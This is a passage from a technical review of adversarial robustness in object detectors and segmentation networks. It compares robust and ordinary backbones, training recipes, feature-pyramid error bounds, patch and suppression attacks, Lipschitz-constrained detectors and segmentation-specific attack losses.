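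Unlike PGD training, the free loop updates the weights on every backward pass. But each perturbation is slightly out of date, because the weights have changed since the loop computed its gradient. The loop also has only a few steps to fit the perturbation to the current images.

A larger m gives the perturbation more steps on each batch but reduces the number of passes through the dataset. With m = 4, a run of 24 epochs goes through the training images six times. *PBCAT* uses m = 8 and 48 epochs, which is also six passes.

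### Robust and ordinary starts compared

The table gives AP50 under A_cls after adversarial training. All the detectors except SSD, which is not in the table, have a ResNet-50 backbone.

| Detector | Dataset and budget | Ordinary start | Robust start | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | VOC, ε = 8 | 19.0 | 32.2 | 13.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | COCO, ε = 4 | 18.6 | 25.5 | 6.9 |
| FCOS | COCO, ε = 4 | 17.7 | 25.2 | 7.5 |
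| DN-DETR | COCO, ε = 4 | 18.4 | 27.7 | 9.3 |

Starting from a robust backbone also improved clean accuracy. On VOC, Faster R-CNN's clean AP50 rose from 58.5 to 69.7. On COCO, the three detectors that started from a robust backbone scored between 46.6 and 49.3 on clean images, while those that started from an ordinary one scored between 35.6 and 44.8.

Most of the gain under attack came from better resistance to the attack rather than better detection in general. When training started from an ordinary backbone, the VOC detector kept 32% of its clean AP50 under A_cls. If the detector trained from a robust backbone had kept the same share of its higher clean score, its AP50 under attack would have been about 23, but it was 32.2.

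The detectors in the VOC comparison differ in more than their backbones. The one with an ordinary start had already learned to detect VOC objects in normal training, while the one with a robust backbone had to learn detection during adversarial training. The recipe's learning rates also suit a robust backbone. But the robust backbone's advantage was about the same size, 13.3 points (29.0 against 15.7), when both detectors started from ImageNet weights and trained with the same settings, without the recipe's special ones.

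The gains on COCO are smaller, possibly because its larger training set helps an ordinary backbone catch up, but the perturbation budget also differs. On VOC, SSD gained less than Faster R-CNN, so the 13-point gain does not apply to every detector.

### Independent evidence from classifiers

Other groups have found the same pattern in image classification. In *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023) studied fine-tuning methods that train only a small part of a network. When these methods started from an ordinary pretrained model, they either failed to produce a robust classifier or produced a much less robust one, even with adversarial fine-tuning.

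Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) found in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* that adversarial fine-tuning of a whole network can fail when the pretrained network is not robust. They fine-tuned an ordinary ResNet-50 this way to distinguish 100 aircraft variants, with ε = 4. It correctly classified 8.4% of clean images and 2.9% of attacked images. A robust ResNet-50 fine-tuned the same way correctly classified 63.1% and 41.8%, respectively.

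They traced the failures to a delay in learning the new task. In normal fine-tuning, accuracy rises from the first epoch, but in adversarial fine-tuning at ε = 4, it took about 10 of the 50 epochs to exceed 5% on a dataset of varied objects, about 25 on car models and more than 30 on aircraft. Longer delays were associated with larger losses of clean accuracy.

Their remedy, epsilon scheduling, is to train on clean images for the first 12 epochs, raise ε steadily until epoch 37, and then hold it at its full value. Each cell in the table gives ConvNeXt-B's percentage accuracy on clean images, then under a ten-step attack.

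| Backbone and training budget | Aircraft | Cars | Varied objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ε fixed at 4 | 7.6, 4.5 | 69.6, 43.2 | 83.3, 61.5 |
| Ordinary, ε rising to 4 | 78.4, 38.0 | 88.9, 57.7 | 89.4, 61.5 |
| Robust, ε fixed at 4 | 78.3, 62.0 | 86.1, 68.4 | 85.2, 67.1 |
| Robust, ε rising to 4 | 80.2, 49.7 | 88.4, 63.9 | 87.9, 66.9 |

With the schedule, the ordinary backbone matched or beat the robust one on clean images. Under attack, it still scored 6 to 24 points lower than the robust backbone trained at a fixed ε. A better training schedule can therefore fix part of an ordinary backbone's disadvantage, but it did not replace robust pretraining. The schedule also made the robust backbone less robust, by as much as 12 points on aircraft.

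Ngnawé and colleagues did not test detectors. The VOC detector that scored 19.0 trained on clean VOC images first, similar to the first phase of their schedule, but its perturbation budget apparently did not rise gradually afterward. In their classification experiments, jumping from zero to the full budget was unstable unless the clean phase was short. A gradual increase might raise the ordinary baseline for detectors and narrow the 13-point difference.

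*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) also suggests that the advantage depends on how a network is fine-tuned. This benchmark adversarially fine-tuned 40 pretrained backbones with two losses on six small classification datasets. Robust backbones took the top three places when training lasted five epochs or updated only the final layer. After 50 epochs of training the whole network, the best robust backbone ranked only ninth out of 80 combinations. The top combination used an ordinary ConvNeXt-B pretrained on ImageNet-22K, a much larger set of images.

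However, the ranking combines accuracy on clean images, natural corruptions and attacks under three norms, so the winner was not necessarily the most robust to the ℓ∞ attacks used in training. The robust backbones were also pretrained only on the standard ImageNet dataset. In the benchmark, settings were tuned separately for each combination, including separate learning rates for the backbone and the final layer. Careful tuning and more pretraining data may make an ordinary backbone more competitive in a detector too, but the detector experiments described here do not test this.

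### How training can erase the advantage

Li and colleagues varied how they trained the robust backbone in Faster R-CNN on VOC. The choice of optimizer and learning rate changed the result by 11 points.

| Training of the robust backbone | AP50 under A_cls |
|---|---|
| AdamW, full learning rate | 21.2 |
| SGD, full learning rate | 29.0 |
| Frozen | 30.0 |
| AdamW, a tenth of the learning rate | 32.2 |

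With AdamW at the full learning rate, starting from the robust backbone instead of an ordinary one raised the score by only 2.2 points, from 19.0 to 21.2. A developer who tried only this setting could easily conclude that robust backbones hardly help detectors.

The way the two optimizers compute a step offers a likely explanation. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), in its simplest form, changes each weight by the learning rate times the gradient, so a weight with a small gradient moves very little. AdamW divides by the recent size of the gradient:

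$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \left( \frac{\bar{g}}{\sqrt{\bar{v}} + \xi} + \kappa\,\theta \right)$$

Here ḡ is a running average of the weight's gradient, v̄ is a running average of the squared gradient, ξ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and κ sets the weight decay. If one weight has a steady gradient of 0.1 and another has one of 0.001, SGD moves the first a hundred times as far, while AdamW moves both by about η per update, apart from weight decay.

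A learning rate of 0.0001 is risky because AdamW could change a backbone weight by several times its own size before the randomly initialized head has learned much. At that rate, a weight whose gradient keeps the same sign moves by about 0.1 in 1,000 updates, while the weights of a 3 by 3 convolution with 256 input channels have a typical size of about 0.03 under a standard initialization. At a tenth of the rate, the same weight would move by about 0.01. Most weights move less than these estimates because real gradients change sign often, and Li and colleagues did not measure how far the backbone's weights moved.

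The features learned on ImageNet provide most of the robustness, since the detector scored 30.0 with its robust backbone frozen. That is 11 points higher than with an ordinary backbone trained adversarially along with the rest of the detector. The new layers still need adversarial training. Awais and colleagues reached only about 20 with a mostly frozen robust backbone and normal training, although they used a different detector. Updating the robust backbone slowly instead of freezing it added 2.2 points to the 30.0, presumably because the features could adapt to detection without losing much of their stability.

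Similarly, Hua and colleagues found that in classifiers, training only a new final layer on top of a robust backbone sometimes worked better than adversarially training the whole network from a random final layer. They therefore trained the final layer adversarially first, then used it as the starting point for training the whole network. A detector could be trained in the same order, with the backbone frozen until the pyramid and head had learned to use its features. The recipe doesn't include this stage, and it is unknown whether it would help detectors.

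### Diagnosing a failed run

If a Faster R-CNN with a robust ResNet-50 scores only about 20 under A_cls on VOC, the backbone has probably lost its robustness during training. The simplest check is to repeat the run with the backbone frozen. If the score rises to about 30, the backbone's updates were too large. The developer can then unfreeze it and either use a tenth of the learning rate or switch from AdamW to SGD.

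If the frozen run also scores badly, the developer can next check the loaded weights. Some detection code skips weights whose names don't match and gives only a warning, which can leave part of the backbone randomly initialised. The developer can reattach the original ImageNet classification layer, attack the classifier and compare its accuracy under attack with the published figure. The images must have the same scaling and colour order as in pretraining. This test should use the backbone as loaded by the detection code, since a separate classifier script may load the weights correctly even if the detection code does not.

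The training attack may also have the wrong strength. Detection code usually normalizes colour values, often by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation of about 57 on the 0 to 255 scale. A budget of 8 on that scale becomes about 0.14 in normalized units. If the code applies a budget of 8/255, or about 0.03, to the normalized values, the real budget is only about 1.8 on the 0 to 255 scale. The detector will then seem robust during training but do badly when tested at ε = 8.

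If clean AP50 stays close to zero for many epochs, this suggests the delay that Ngnawé and colleagues observed. Starting with a smaller ε and raising it gradually may help. But their schedule for doing this made classifiers with robust backbones less robust, so it makes sense to try it only if training at a fixed ε fails.

If the same detector scores far above 32 on VOC at ε = 8, the developer should try a stronger test attack before crediting the training method.

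### What the training costs

Robust pretraining on ImageNet takes about three to four times as much compute as normal pretraining, according to Li and colleagues. This matches training with two or three attack steps, since a k-step attack multiplies the compute by k + 1. A research group has to pretrain each backbone only once and can reuse it in any number of detectors, and a developer who downloads a published backbone needs no extra compute for pretraining.

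Adversarially training the detector also takes modest compute. *PBCAT* reports that the recipe took 34 hours for Faster R-CNN, 26 for FCOS and 32 for DN-DETR on COCO with eight NVIDIA 3090 graphics cards. Adding patches to the training images raised these times to 44, 38 and 48 hours, mainly because the code chose the patch locations on the CPU.

Using attacks that require more compute during training brought almost no benefit. On VOC, Li and colleagues replaced the free loop with ten-step PGD, which took ten times the compute, and AP50 under A_cls rose only from 32.2 to 32.4. If training time on COCO grew by the same factor, the 34-hour Faster R-CNN run would take about two weeks.

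Ten times as much training from an ordinary backbone also did not close the gap, so a group with spare compute would do better to use it on a stronger robust backbone.

Adversarial training takes much more compute for detectors whose backbones have no published robust version. *PBCAT* leaves out the widely used YOLO detectors for this reason. Recent YOLO models have custom backbones, which a developer would first have to train adversarially on ImageNet.

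### Patches and printed clothing

The main tests of the recipe use A_cls, A_reg and A_cwa, which closely resemble the attacks used in training. Lébé and colleagues warn that adversarial training of detectors usually depends on a particular attack objective, budget and loss, and may not protect against other attacks or carry over to other architectures.

*PBCAT* tests the recipe against a different kind of attack, meant to hide a person from the detector. AdvPatch puts a patch on the person, AdvTexture covers their clothes with a repeating pattern, and AdvCaT uses one that looks like camouflage. The tests apply the patches to photographs and the clothing to a 3D figure placed in background scenes. The attacks target each defended detector directly. The table gives AP50 for detecting people with Faster R-CNN.

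| Training | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| MTD, ordinary backbone | 54.6 | 1.4 | 34.5 |
| Li and colleagues' recipe, robust backbone | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| *PBCAT*, robust backbone | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

Although the recipe trains only on small changes, it protected substantially against all three attacks. Its advantage over MTD was large for AdvTexture but only 1.5 points for AdvPatch. The two methods use different attack losses, so the backbone may not account for the whole difference.

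The protection did not extend reliably to other detectors. For FCOS, the recipe lowered AP50 under AdvPatch from 53.9 to 29.9, although it helped against both clothing attacks, AdvTexture and AdvCaT. For DN-DETR, it raised AP50 under AdvPatch from 2.4 to 23.5 but left it at 0.0 under AdvTexture and 0.1 under AdvCaT. DN-DETR had gained the most from a robust backbone under A_cls on COCO, so a large gain against small whole-image changes does not predict protection against physical attacks.

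*PBCAT* improves on these results by training on both patches and small changes to the whole image. It places a patch at a random position inside some bounding boxes, divides it into 64 squares and perturbs only the half with the largest gradients. Pixel values in these squares can change by up to 64 on the 0 to 255 scale, while those in the rest of the image can change by up to 4.

Both kinds of perturbation matter. A detector trained only on plain square patches scored 35.4 under AdvPatch, 1.6 under AdvTexture and 0.8 under AdvCaT, about as low as with normal training. Adding the small whole-image changes raised the scores to 72.8, 24.9 and 19.5. If the patch-only detector also started from the robust backbone, as the method's default settings suggest, adversarial training on patches alone can remove almost as much of the backbone's robustness as normal training does.

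### Remaining accuracy loss and replication

Detectors trained with the recipe still lose a lot of accuracy on clean images. Faster R-CNN's clean AP50 is 69.7 on VOC, compared with 80.4 under normal training, and 49.3 on COCO, compared with 62.2. A robust backbone makes the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness less severe, but a developer who expects few attacks may still prefer normal training.

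The direct evidence for detectors also comes from one research group. *PBCAT* supports the recipe but shares two authors with the original study, Xiao Li and Xiaolin Hu, and no independent replication on detectors appears to exist. The work on classifiers supports the general idea, but it can't show how much a detector gains or which learning rate is best for its backbone. Another group could use Li and colleagues' published weights to test the detectors against new attacks without retraining them. Checking the comparison between starting from robust and ordinary backbones would require new training runs, ideally several for each backbone, with the learning rate tuned separately for both.

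## How detection heads and feature pyramids add vulnerability

A detector can fail under attack even when its backbone is robust. Robust pretraining stabilises the features used to assign a single ImageNet label to an image, but a detector's pyramid and head use features from many positions and several resolutions. Small changes in these features can make boxes appear or vanish. However, when researchers trained whole detectors adversarially, the type of head made little difference to robustness, and the backbone mattered more. No published experiment appears to isolate the contribution of the feature pyramid or the region proposal network.

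### Features that the ImageNet label does not protect

A ResNet classifier computes its class scores from the average of C5 over all positions. For a 224 by 224 image, C5 has 49 positions. If an attack changes a feature by 0.49 at one position, the average changes by only 0.01, but a detection head that reads that position receives the whole change. The ImageNet loss only weakly penalizes such local changes.

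Adversarial training on ImageNet class labels also leaves some features unprotected. Suppose the class scores depend on a feature z₁ but not on z₂, which encodes the position of an object's left edge. The training keeps z₁ stable but doesn't limit how much an attack can change z₂, so a box head that learns to use z₂ will be easy to attack.

Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, found this kind of weakness inside robust classifiers. They split each classifier f into an early part h and a late part g, so that f(x) = g(h(x)), and attacked the features h(x) directly. They scaled these attacks to how much ordinary adversarial images changed the same features. The late parts were less accurate under these attacks than the whole classifiers were under attacks on the image.

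They explain the result with the same kind of bound as *CARTL*, which multiplies the most that each part of a network can amplify a change in its input. If neither the early part nor the late part amplifies changes much, neither does the whole network. The whole network can also have low amplification when the late part amplifies changes, provided the early part shrinks them enough. In the experiments, adversarial training lowered the estimated amplification of the whole network but did not consistently lower that of the late parts.

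However, an attacker can't set the features directly, and some feature changes may be impossible to produce with a small change to the image. Kumari and colleagues built an image attack that exploits the weak inner layers. On CIFAR-10 it reduced accuracy to 47.46%, about the same as ten-step PGD (47.41%), so exploiting those layers gave almost no advantage in changing the predicted label. The weakness could matter more in a detector, whose head uses inner feature maps directly, but these experiments covered only classifiers.

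Adversarial training can also target inner features. Kumari and colleagues fine-tuned robust classifiers on attacks against both the image and one inner layer. On CIFAR-10, this gave 53.0% accuracy under 100-step PGD, compared with 46.2% after the same amount of ordinary adversarial fine-tuning. A backbone trained this way might suit detection better, but this too is untested.

### How changes add up in a feature pyramid

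A feature pyramid passes changes in the coarse maps down to the finer ones. Before its final convolutions, it computes

$$P_l = \mathrm{lateral}_l(C_l) + \mathrm{upsample}(P_{l+1})$$

for levels 4, 3 and 2, and P₅ is simply lateral₅(C₅). The lateral step is a convolution that reduces each feature vector to 256 numbers.

Let c_l be the largest change that an attack causes to any value in C_l, and let a_l be the most that the lateral convolution can multiply it by. Upsampling by copying values does not alter the largest change. The change in a sum is at most the sum of the changes, so

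$$\|\Delta P_l\|_\infty \le a_l c_l + \|\Delta P_{l+1}\|_\infty$$

Applying this inequality repeatedly from the top of the pyramid gives

$$\|\Delta P_l\|_\infty \le \sum_{k=l}^{5} a_k c_k$$

If an attack changes values in each of the four backbone maps by at most 0.1, and every lateral convolution has a gain of 1.5, each level adds 0.15 to the bound on the change. The bound is then 0.15 for P5, 0.30 for P4, 0.45 for P3 and 0.60 for P2. If the next convolution also has a gain of 1.5, the bound for P2 rises to 0.90 before the features reach the head.

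These numbers are calculated upper bounds. To reach 0.60, the changes from all four levels must have the same sign at the same position and channel. If their signs were random and independent, they would typically add up to about 0.30. The clean values from the four levels also add up, so the change may not grow relative to the features.

One image perturbation would also have to cause the worst change at every level at once. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) gives some reason to doubt that this happens easily. It reports that an attack on the final output of a ResNet-152 classifier only partly corrupted the inner layers. Simple classifiers trained on those layers showed that their features still resembled the original class. But that attack targeted only the final output, whereas an attack on a detector can follow gradients through every pyramid level.

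The gain of 1.5 is also only an example. In a ResNet-50, the lateral convolution for C5 has 2,048 input channels, and under a standard initialization its weights have a typical size of about 0.022. The gain is about 40 if the changes in all channels match the signs of the weights, but typically about 1 if the signs of the changes are random. The gain therefore depends heavily on whether an attack can coordinate its changes across channels. A robust backbone makes the changes c_l smaller, and adversarial training of the pyramid can make it less sensitive to the changes that remain.

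### Proposals, thresholds and non-maximum suppression

After the feature pyramid, a detector makes a series of yes-or-no decisions. With a score threshold of 0.5, it discards a box whose score falls from 0.51 to 0.49. The large number of candidate boxes also makes false detections easier to cause. If an attack pushes one in 10,000 of the roughly 256,000 anchors in an 800 by 1,280 photograph over the threshold, about 26 boxes appear before non-maximum suppression.

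An attack on the region proposal network can keep an object from reaching the detection head. *Robust Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Proposal-based Models* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2018) introduces R-AP, an attack that uses only this network's outputs. It lowers the scores of proposals that overlap real objects and shifts their boxes far out of place. On 3,000 COCO images, it reduced the AP50 of a normally trained Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 from 59.5 to 10.5. Random noise changed AP50 by less than a point.

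R-AP limits distortion with an image-quality measure that allows a typical brightness change of up to about 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, so the result is not directly comparable with ℓ∞ scores. The result also doesn't show that the proposal network is the weak part, because the attack's gradient passes through an ordinary backbone, which may cause most of the vulnerability.

Having many proposals can also protect an object. *Using LIP to Gloss Over Faces in Single-Stage Face Detection Networks* (2017) explains that an attacker has to defeat every proposal associated with an object, because one remaining high-scoring proposal is enough to detect it.

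Detectors without a proposal stage are also vulnerable. Lébé and colleagues report that DAG, an attack that assigns wrong labels to region proposals, reduced the standard SSD detector to 0.0 AP50, even though SSD has no proposals. This result conflicts with *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020), which argues that DAG can't be extended to one-stage detectors.

Non-maximum suppression can also be attacked. *Daedalus* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2019) evades it by shrinking the predicted boxes. Two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels whose centres are 20 pixels apart horizontally have an IoU of 0.67, so suppression at a threshold of 0.5 deletes one of them. If an attack shrinks both to 20 by 20 pixels, they no longer overlap and both remain. The attack raised the share of false positives among the detections to 99.9% and reduced mean average precision to zero.

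Other attacks slow the detector down. In *Phantom Sponges*, Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022) computed one perturbation that can be applied to many images to add large numbers of phantom objects while preserving the real detections. Non-maximum suppression compares boxes in pairs, so ten times as many boxes can require about a hundred times as many comparisons. Such an attack may barely change AP50, so developers of real-time systems should also measure the processing time per image.

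DETR-type detectors avoid this attack because they have no suppression step, but that doesn't make them robust in general. A normally trained DN-DETR scored only 0.2 AP50 under A_cls in Li and colleagues' tests.

### Three heads with the same backbone

If some heads added much more vulnerability than others, detectors with the same backbone should perform very differently under attack. The table compares AP50 at ε = 4 for the COCO detectors that Li and colleagues trained adversarially from robust backbones.

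| Detector | ResNet-50: A_cls | A_reg | A_cwa | ConvNeXt-T: A_cls | A_reg | A_cwa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 25.5 | 40.5 | 29.3 | 32.4 | 46.4 | 35.9 |
| FCOS | 25.2 | 44.4 | 24.0 | 31.7 | 50.8 | 30.4 |
| DN-DETR | 27.7 | 43.8 | 27.4 | 32.0 | 47.4 | 30.9 |

Under A_cls, the spread shrinks from 2.5 points with ResNet-50 to 0.7 with ConvNeXt-T. Li and colleagues conclude that the parts outside the backbone may not be critical to robustness when the backbone is robust.

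The heads differ more under the other attacks. Under A_cwa, the gap between the best and worst detectors is more than 5 points with either backbone. When detectors are compared by their lowest scores across the three attacks, the gap is 3.4 points with ResNet-50 and 2.0 with ConvNeXt-T. Switching from ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt-T raises those lowest scores by 3.5 to 6.9 points. The backbone still matters more than the head, but by less than the A_cls results alone suggest.

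The comparison with DN-DETR can't isolate the effect of the feature pyramid. Li and colleagues ran DN-DETR on features of a single resolution, but it also has a transformer, no anchors and no suppression step. It had the highest score under A_cls with ResNet-50, as one would expect if a pyramid did harm, but this lead disappeared with ConvNeXt-T.

All three heads were trained on attacked images, so their similar scores do not show that a normally trained head is safe on a robust backbone. On VOC, detectors with frozen or mostly frozen robust backbones scored 30.0 with adversarially trained new layers and about 20 with normally trained ones. This suggests that a normally trained head is not safe, although the scores come from different detectors.

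*SemSegBench & DetecBench* compares many more heads, in detectors with ordinary training. DETR-type detectors had the highest clean accuracy but were no more robust than other types, except for a few with large Swin backbones. TOOD, a one-stage detector, was relatively robust with Swin-B but among the least robust with ConvNeXt-B. Because the published models differ in many ways, these comparisons can't show what caused the differences in results.

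### Attacks that transfer between detectors

Li and colleagues applied one detector's perturbations to another, which also helps to separate the head's effect from the backbone's. The lower the second detector's AP50 under these perturbations, the more weaknesses the two are likely to share.

| Target detector | Attacked directly | Perturbations from another head, same backbone | Perturbations from another backbone |
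|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS, ResNet-50 | 25.2 | 29.3 (from Faster R-CNN) | 33.6 (one source) |
| DN-DETR, ResNet-50 | 27.7 | 33.9 to 34.0 | 35.3 to 35.9 |
| Faster R-CNN, ConvNeXt-T | 32.4 | 36.3 (from FCOS) | 41.0 to 42.6 |

Attacks transferred more easily between heads than between backbones, which suggests that much of a detector's weakness comes from its backbone. The head still matters, since changing only the source's head raised DN-DETR's AP50 by about 6 points over a direct attack, and changing the backbone as well added far less. Detectors with the same backbone also started from the same pretrained weights, so the table does not show how well attacks transfer between separately trained backbones of the same design.

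R-AP shows a similar pattern in normally trained detectors. Perturbations computed on a Faster R-CNN with VGG-16, an older convolutional backbone, reduced that detector's AP50 from 59.2 to 5.1. The same perturbations reduced the AP50 of a Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 only from 59.5 to 47.9. The attack transferred poorly even though both detectors had the same type of proposal network and head.

### Missed objects, false objects and small objects

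Li and colleagues used COCO's analysis tool to sort the detectors' errors into poor localization, confusion between classes, background mistaken for objects, and missed objects. For all three detectors, A_cls mainly caused the last two.

Both errors concern whether an object is present, which ImageNet pretraining doesn't directly train a model to decide. Every ImageNet training image has an object label, so the classifier is never trained to predict that no object is present. A detector has to learn this during its own training and apply it at thousands of positions. This difference could explain the errors, but Li and colleagues did not test it.

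Detection accuracy suffered most on small objects. For the detectors with robust ResNet-50 backbones, the table gives COCO's stricter AP on clean images and under A_cls, and the share of clean AP that remains under A_cls.

| Detector | Small objects | Medium objects | Large objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 15.0, 5.6 (37%) | 32.4, 14.9 (46%) | 40.7, 22.2 (55%) |
| FCOS | 16.4, 6.4 (39%) | 33.2, 16.0 (48%) | 40.8, 22.4 (55%) |
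| DN-DETR | 12.5, 5.3 (42%) | 34.1, 17.7 (52%) | 49.6, 26.7 (54%) |

Even with the more robust ConvNeXt-T, AP on small objects under attack was only 7.1 to 8.6. Li and colleagues conclude that robustness at each object size depends on clean accuracy at that size. Clean accuracy is only part of the explanation, because small objects also lost a larger share of their clean AP.

The pattern fits the pyramid bound, in which changes build up towards the fine levels that handle small objects. But DN-DETR has no pyramid and shows nearly the same pattern, so there are probably other causes. A small object covers few positions, which leaves less evidence to outweigh a local change. The metric also penalizes the same shift more for small boxes. A sideways shift of 4 pixels lowers the IoU to 0.67 for a box 20 pixels wide, but only to 0.96 for one 200 pixels wide.

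### Early layers and smaller heads

Li and colleagues support the importance of early layers with a classifier test, in which adversarially training the shallow half of a ResNet-50 gave 38.6% accuracy under PGD, against 9.9% for the deep half. However, they divided the network by number of parameters, so the halves have very different numbers of layers. The last of ResNet-50's four stages holds over 60% of its convolutional parameters, so the shallow half must include the first three stages, or about 40 of the 50 layers, while the deep half has at most about ten. Part of the gap in accuracy may reflect how many layers could adapt.

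Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, split ResNet and VGG classifiers into six modules, then reset and retrained some of them while freezing the rest. Adversarially retraining only the late modules of an ordinary classifier did not make it robust. In the opposite test on CIFAR-10, non-adversarially retraining just the first two modules of a robust classifier removed its robustness with little effect on clean accuracy.

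The ImageNet tests covered only ResNet-50, and in them the middle modules mattered too. Retraining that left out the first two modules still gave poor robustness. These results support the view that late layers can't easily repair fragile early features. But a detection head differs from a classifier's late layers because a feature pyramid gives it direct access to the early feature maps.

Siddiqui and Breuel also compared the features of clean and attacked images. In an ordinary ResNet-50, the features already differed after the first block and hardly overlapped after the fourth, even at positions likely to show background. A head trained only on clean images would therefore receive features unlike any in its training, which may help explain why attacks cause false detections in the background.

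If the head adds little robustness, shrinking it should do little harm. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues' redesigned detectors became slightly more robust even though the part of Faster R-CNN outside the backbone shrank from 17.7 to 7.3 million parameters and DN-DETR's transformer encoder went from six layers to three. However, the deeper backbones could account for the whole gain. DN-DETR's total computation also rose by about 10%, so its improvement did not come purely from moving computation from the head to the backbone. Its AP on small objects under attack fell from 7.1 to 6.9.

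### Limiting sensitivity by design

LipSSD addresses error growth more directly. Lébé and colleagues rebuilt the convolutions in SSD's backbone and classification head so that none can enlarge a change in its input, as measured by the ℓ2 norm. They also replaced the activation functions and all but one of the pooling layers with versions that have the same property. The remaining pooling layer can triple a change.

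LipSSD leaves the box head unconstrained and uses the same score threshold and non-maximum suppression as an ordinary SSD. Even so, it resisted attacks on the boxes much better. On VOC, with an ℓ2 budget of 3, it scored 33.2 AP50 under A_reg, compared with 2.6 for the ordinary SSD. Stable features seem to protect even an unconstrained head, although the constrained classification head probably helped too, since AP50 depends on both heads.

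LipSSD takes about twice as long to train, although the finished detector runs at normal speed. Its constraints also rule out loading ordinary pretrained weights, so it does not benefit from ImageNet pretraining, which may be one reason for its low clean score on VOC. Lébé and colleagues suggest pretraining a constrained backbone on ImageNet, but they have not tried it.

In an additional experiment, LipFCOS applies the constraints to the backbone, feature pyramid and most of the head of an FCOS detector. The table compares both designs with their ordinary versions at an ℓ2 budget of 1. The attacked scores on LARD, a dataset of runway images from flight simulators, come from 1,000 test images.

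| Detector | KITTI: clean | A_cls | LARD: clean | A_cls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 79.8 | 22.9 | 95.1 | 2.6 |
| LipSSD | 76.8 | 65.3 | 94.8 | 22.4 |
| FCOS | 78.7 | 35.1 | 96.5 | 16.0 |
| LipFCOS | 74.7 | 69.0 | 88.8 | 67.1 |

LipFCOS shows that a detector with a pyramid can be much more robust than usual at this small budget. On LARD, it gains far more robustness than LipSSD but also loses far more clean accuracy. Lébé and colleagues constrained the backbone and head as well as the pyramid, so the experiment does not show how much the constrained pyramid contributes. Their method does not yet cover every type of detector. They left out transformers because limiting the sensitivity of self-attention is still an open problem, and they describe the proposal stage of two-stage detectors as harder to control.

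### The missing experiment on pyramids and proposals

The closest controlled comparison of feature pyramids tests natural changes in images. In *COCO-O*, Mao, Chen and colleagues tested detectors on sketches, cartoons, paintings, tattoos, handmade objects and scenes in bad weather. They changed one part of a Faster R-CNN at a time. Their baseline, with a ResNet-50 backbone and a standard pyramid, scored 16.4 AP on these images.

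Two alternative pyramids scored 16.8 and 15.1, four alternative heads scored between 17.2 and 18.6, and other backbones scored between 19.1 and 24.9. NAS-FPN, a pyramid designed by automated search, scored lowest, even though it had slightly improved AP on ordinary COCO images. The choice of pyramid can therefore affect robustness to unusual images, but the backbone again mattered most. The study did not repeat this comparison under adversarial attack.

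*Rethinking U-net Skip Connections for Biomedical Image Segmentation* (2024) examines U-Net, whose skip connections pass early features to later layers much as a pyramid's lateral connections do. Removing the highest-resolution connection improved results by up to 13% on medical images from a different source, but removing all the skip connections made results worse than keeping them all. Some early features may therefore hurt results more than they help, although these tests did not include adversarial attacks.

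On the other hand, *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) found that networks combining predictions from several resized copies of an image resisted white-box attacks better than networks using a single copy. Combining scales can apparently make attacks harder as well as easier. But resizing the input is different from merging feature maps, and the attacks tested were weaker than those now in use.

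To test the pyramid's effect directly, researchers could freeze one robust backbone and train several detectors on it that differ only in the pyramid, such as a full pyramid, one without its finest lateral connection, and a single-resolution map. They would need to train each version both normally and adversarially, since the pyramid may do harm only after normal training. They could then attack each detector and measure the relative change in every map from C2 to C5 and P2 to P5, which would show whether changes build up towards the finer levels. To test the proposal network, they could attack the image but give the head the proposals from the clean version. The AP50 recovered would estimate how much of the damage passes through the proposals.

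## Measuring a segmentation network's robustness

A segmentation network's robustness is even easier to overestimate than a detector's. Croce and colleagues test PASCAL VOC images at 473 by 473 pixels, so one perturbation has to change about 224,000 labels. PGD on the ordinary loss does this badly because the pixels that are already misclassified have the most influence on each step. Attacks designed for segmentation reduce that influence, and one well-known defence has almost no robustness against them.

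### Why cross-entropy misdirects the attack

PGD normally maximises the sum of the pixels' cross-entropy losses. For one pixel, let u_k be the network's raw score for class k, p_k the predicted probability of that class, and y the correct class. The loss is −log p_y, and its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L_{CE}}{\partial u_k} = p_k - [k = y]$$

where the bracket is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. With K classes, the squared length of this gradient lies between two bounds:

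$$\frac{K}{K-1}(1-p_y)^2 \;\le\; \|\nabla_u L_{CE}\|_2^2 \;\le\; (1-p_y)^2 + (1-p_y)$$

Both bounds rise as p_y falls. For VOC's 21 classes (20 kinds of object plus background), they are zero when the network is certain of the correct class, and 1.05 and 2 when p_y is zero. The attacker gains nothing by lowering p_y further at a pixel that is already misclassified, but such pixels tend to dominate the gradient.

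Suppose a network classifies two pixels into two classes. Pixel A is still correct, with a correct-class probability p_y of 0.6, and pixel B is already wrong, with p_y = 0.01. As a pixel's margin (the correct class's score minus the other class's score) falls, its cross-entropy rises at a rate of 1 − p_y, which is 0.4 for A and 0.99 for B.

Suppose that raising one colour value by one unit lowers A's margin by 1 and raises B's by 0.5. The total loss then changes at a rate of 0.4 − 0.99 × 0.5 = −0.095, so PGD lowers the colour value. This increases A's margin and reduces B's, although B is already misclassified. Raising the value by 0.41 units would have left both pixels wrong, since A would have flipped and B's p_y would have risen only from 1% to 1.2%.

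### SegPGD and CosPGD

Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SegPGD*, split the loss into a part for correct pixels and a part for wrong ones, and change the balance at each step t of T:

$$L = (1-\lambda)\sum_{\text{correct}} \ell_i + \lambda \sum_{\text{wrong}} \ell_i, \qquad \lambda = \frac{t-1}{2T}$$

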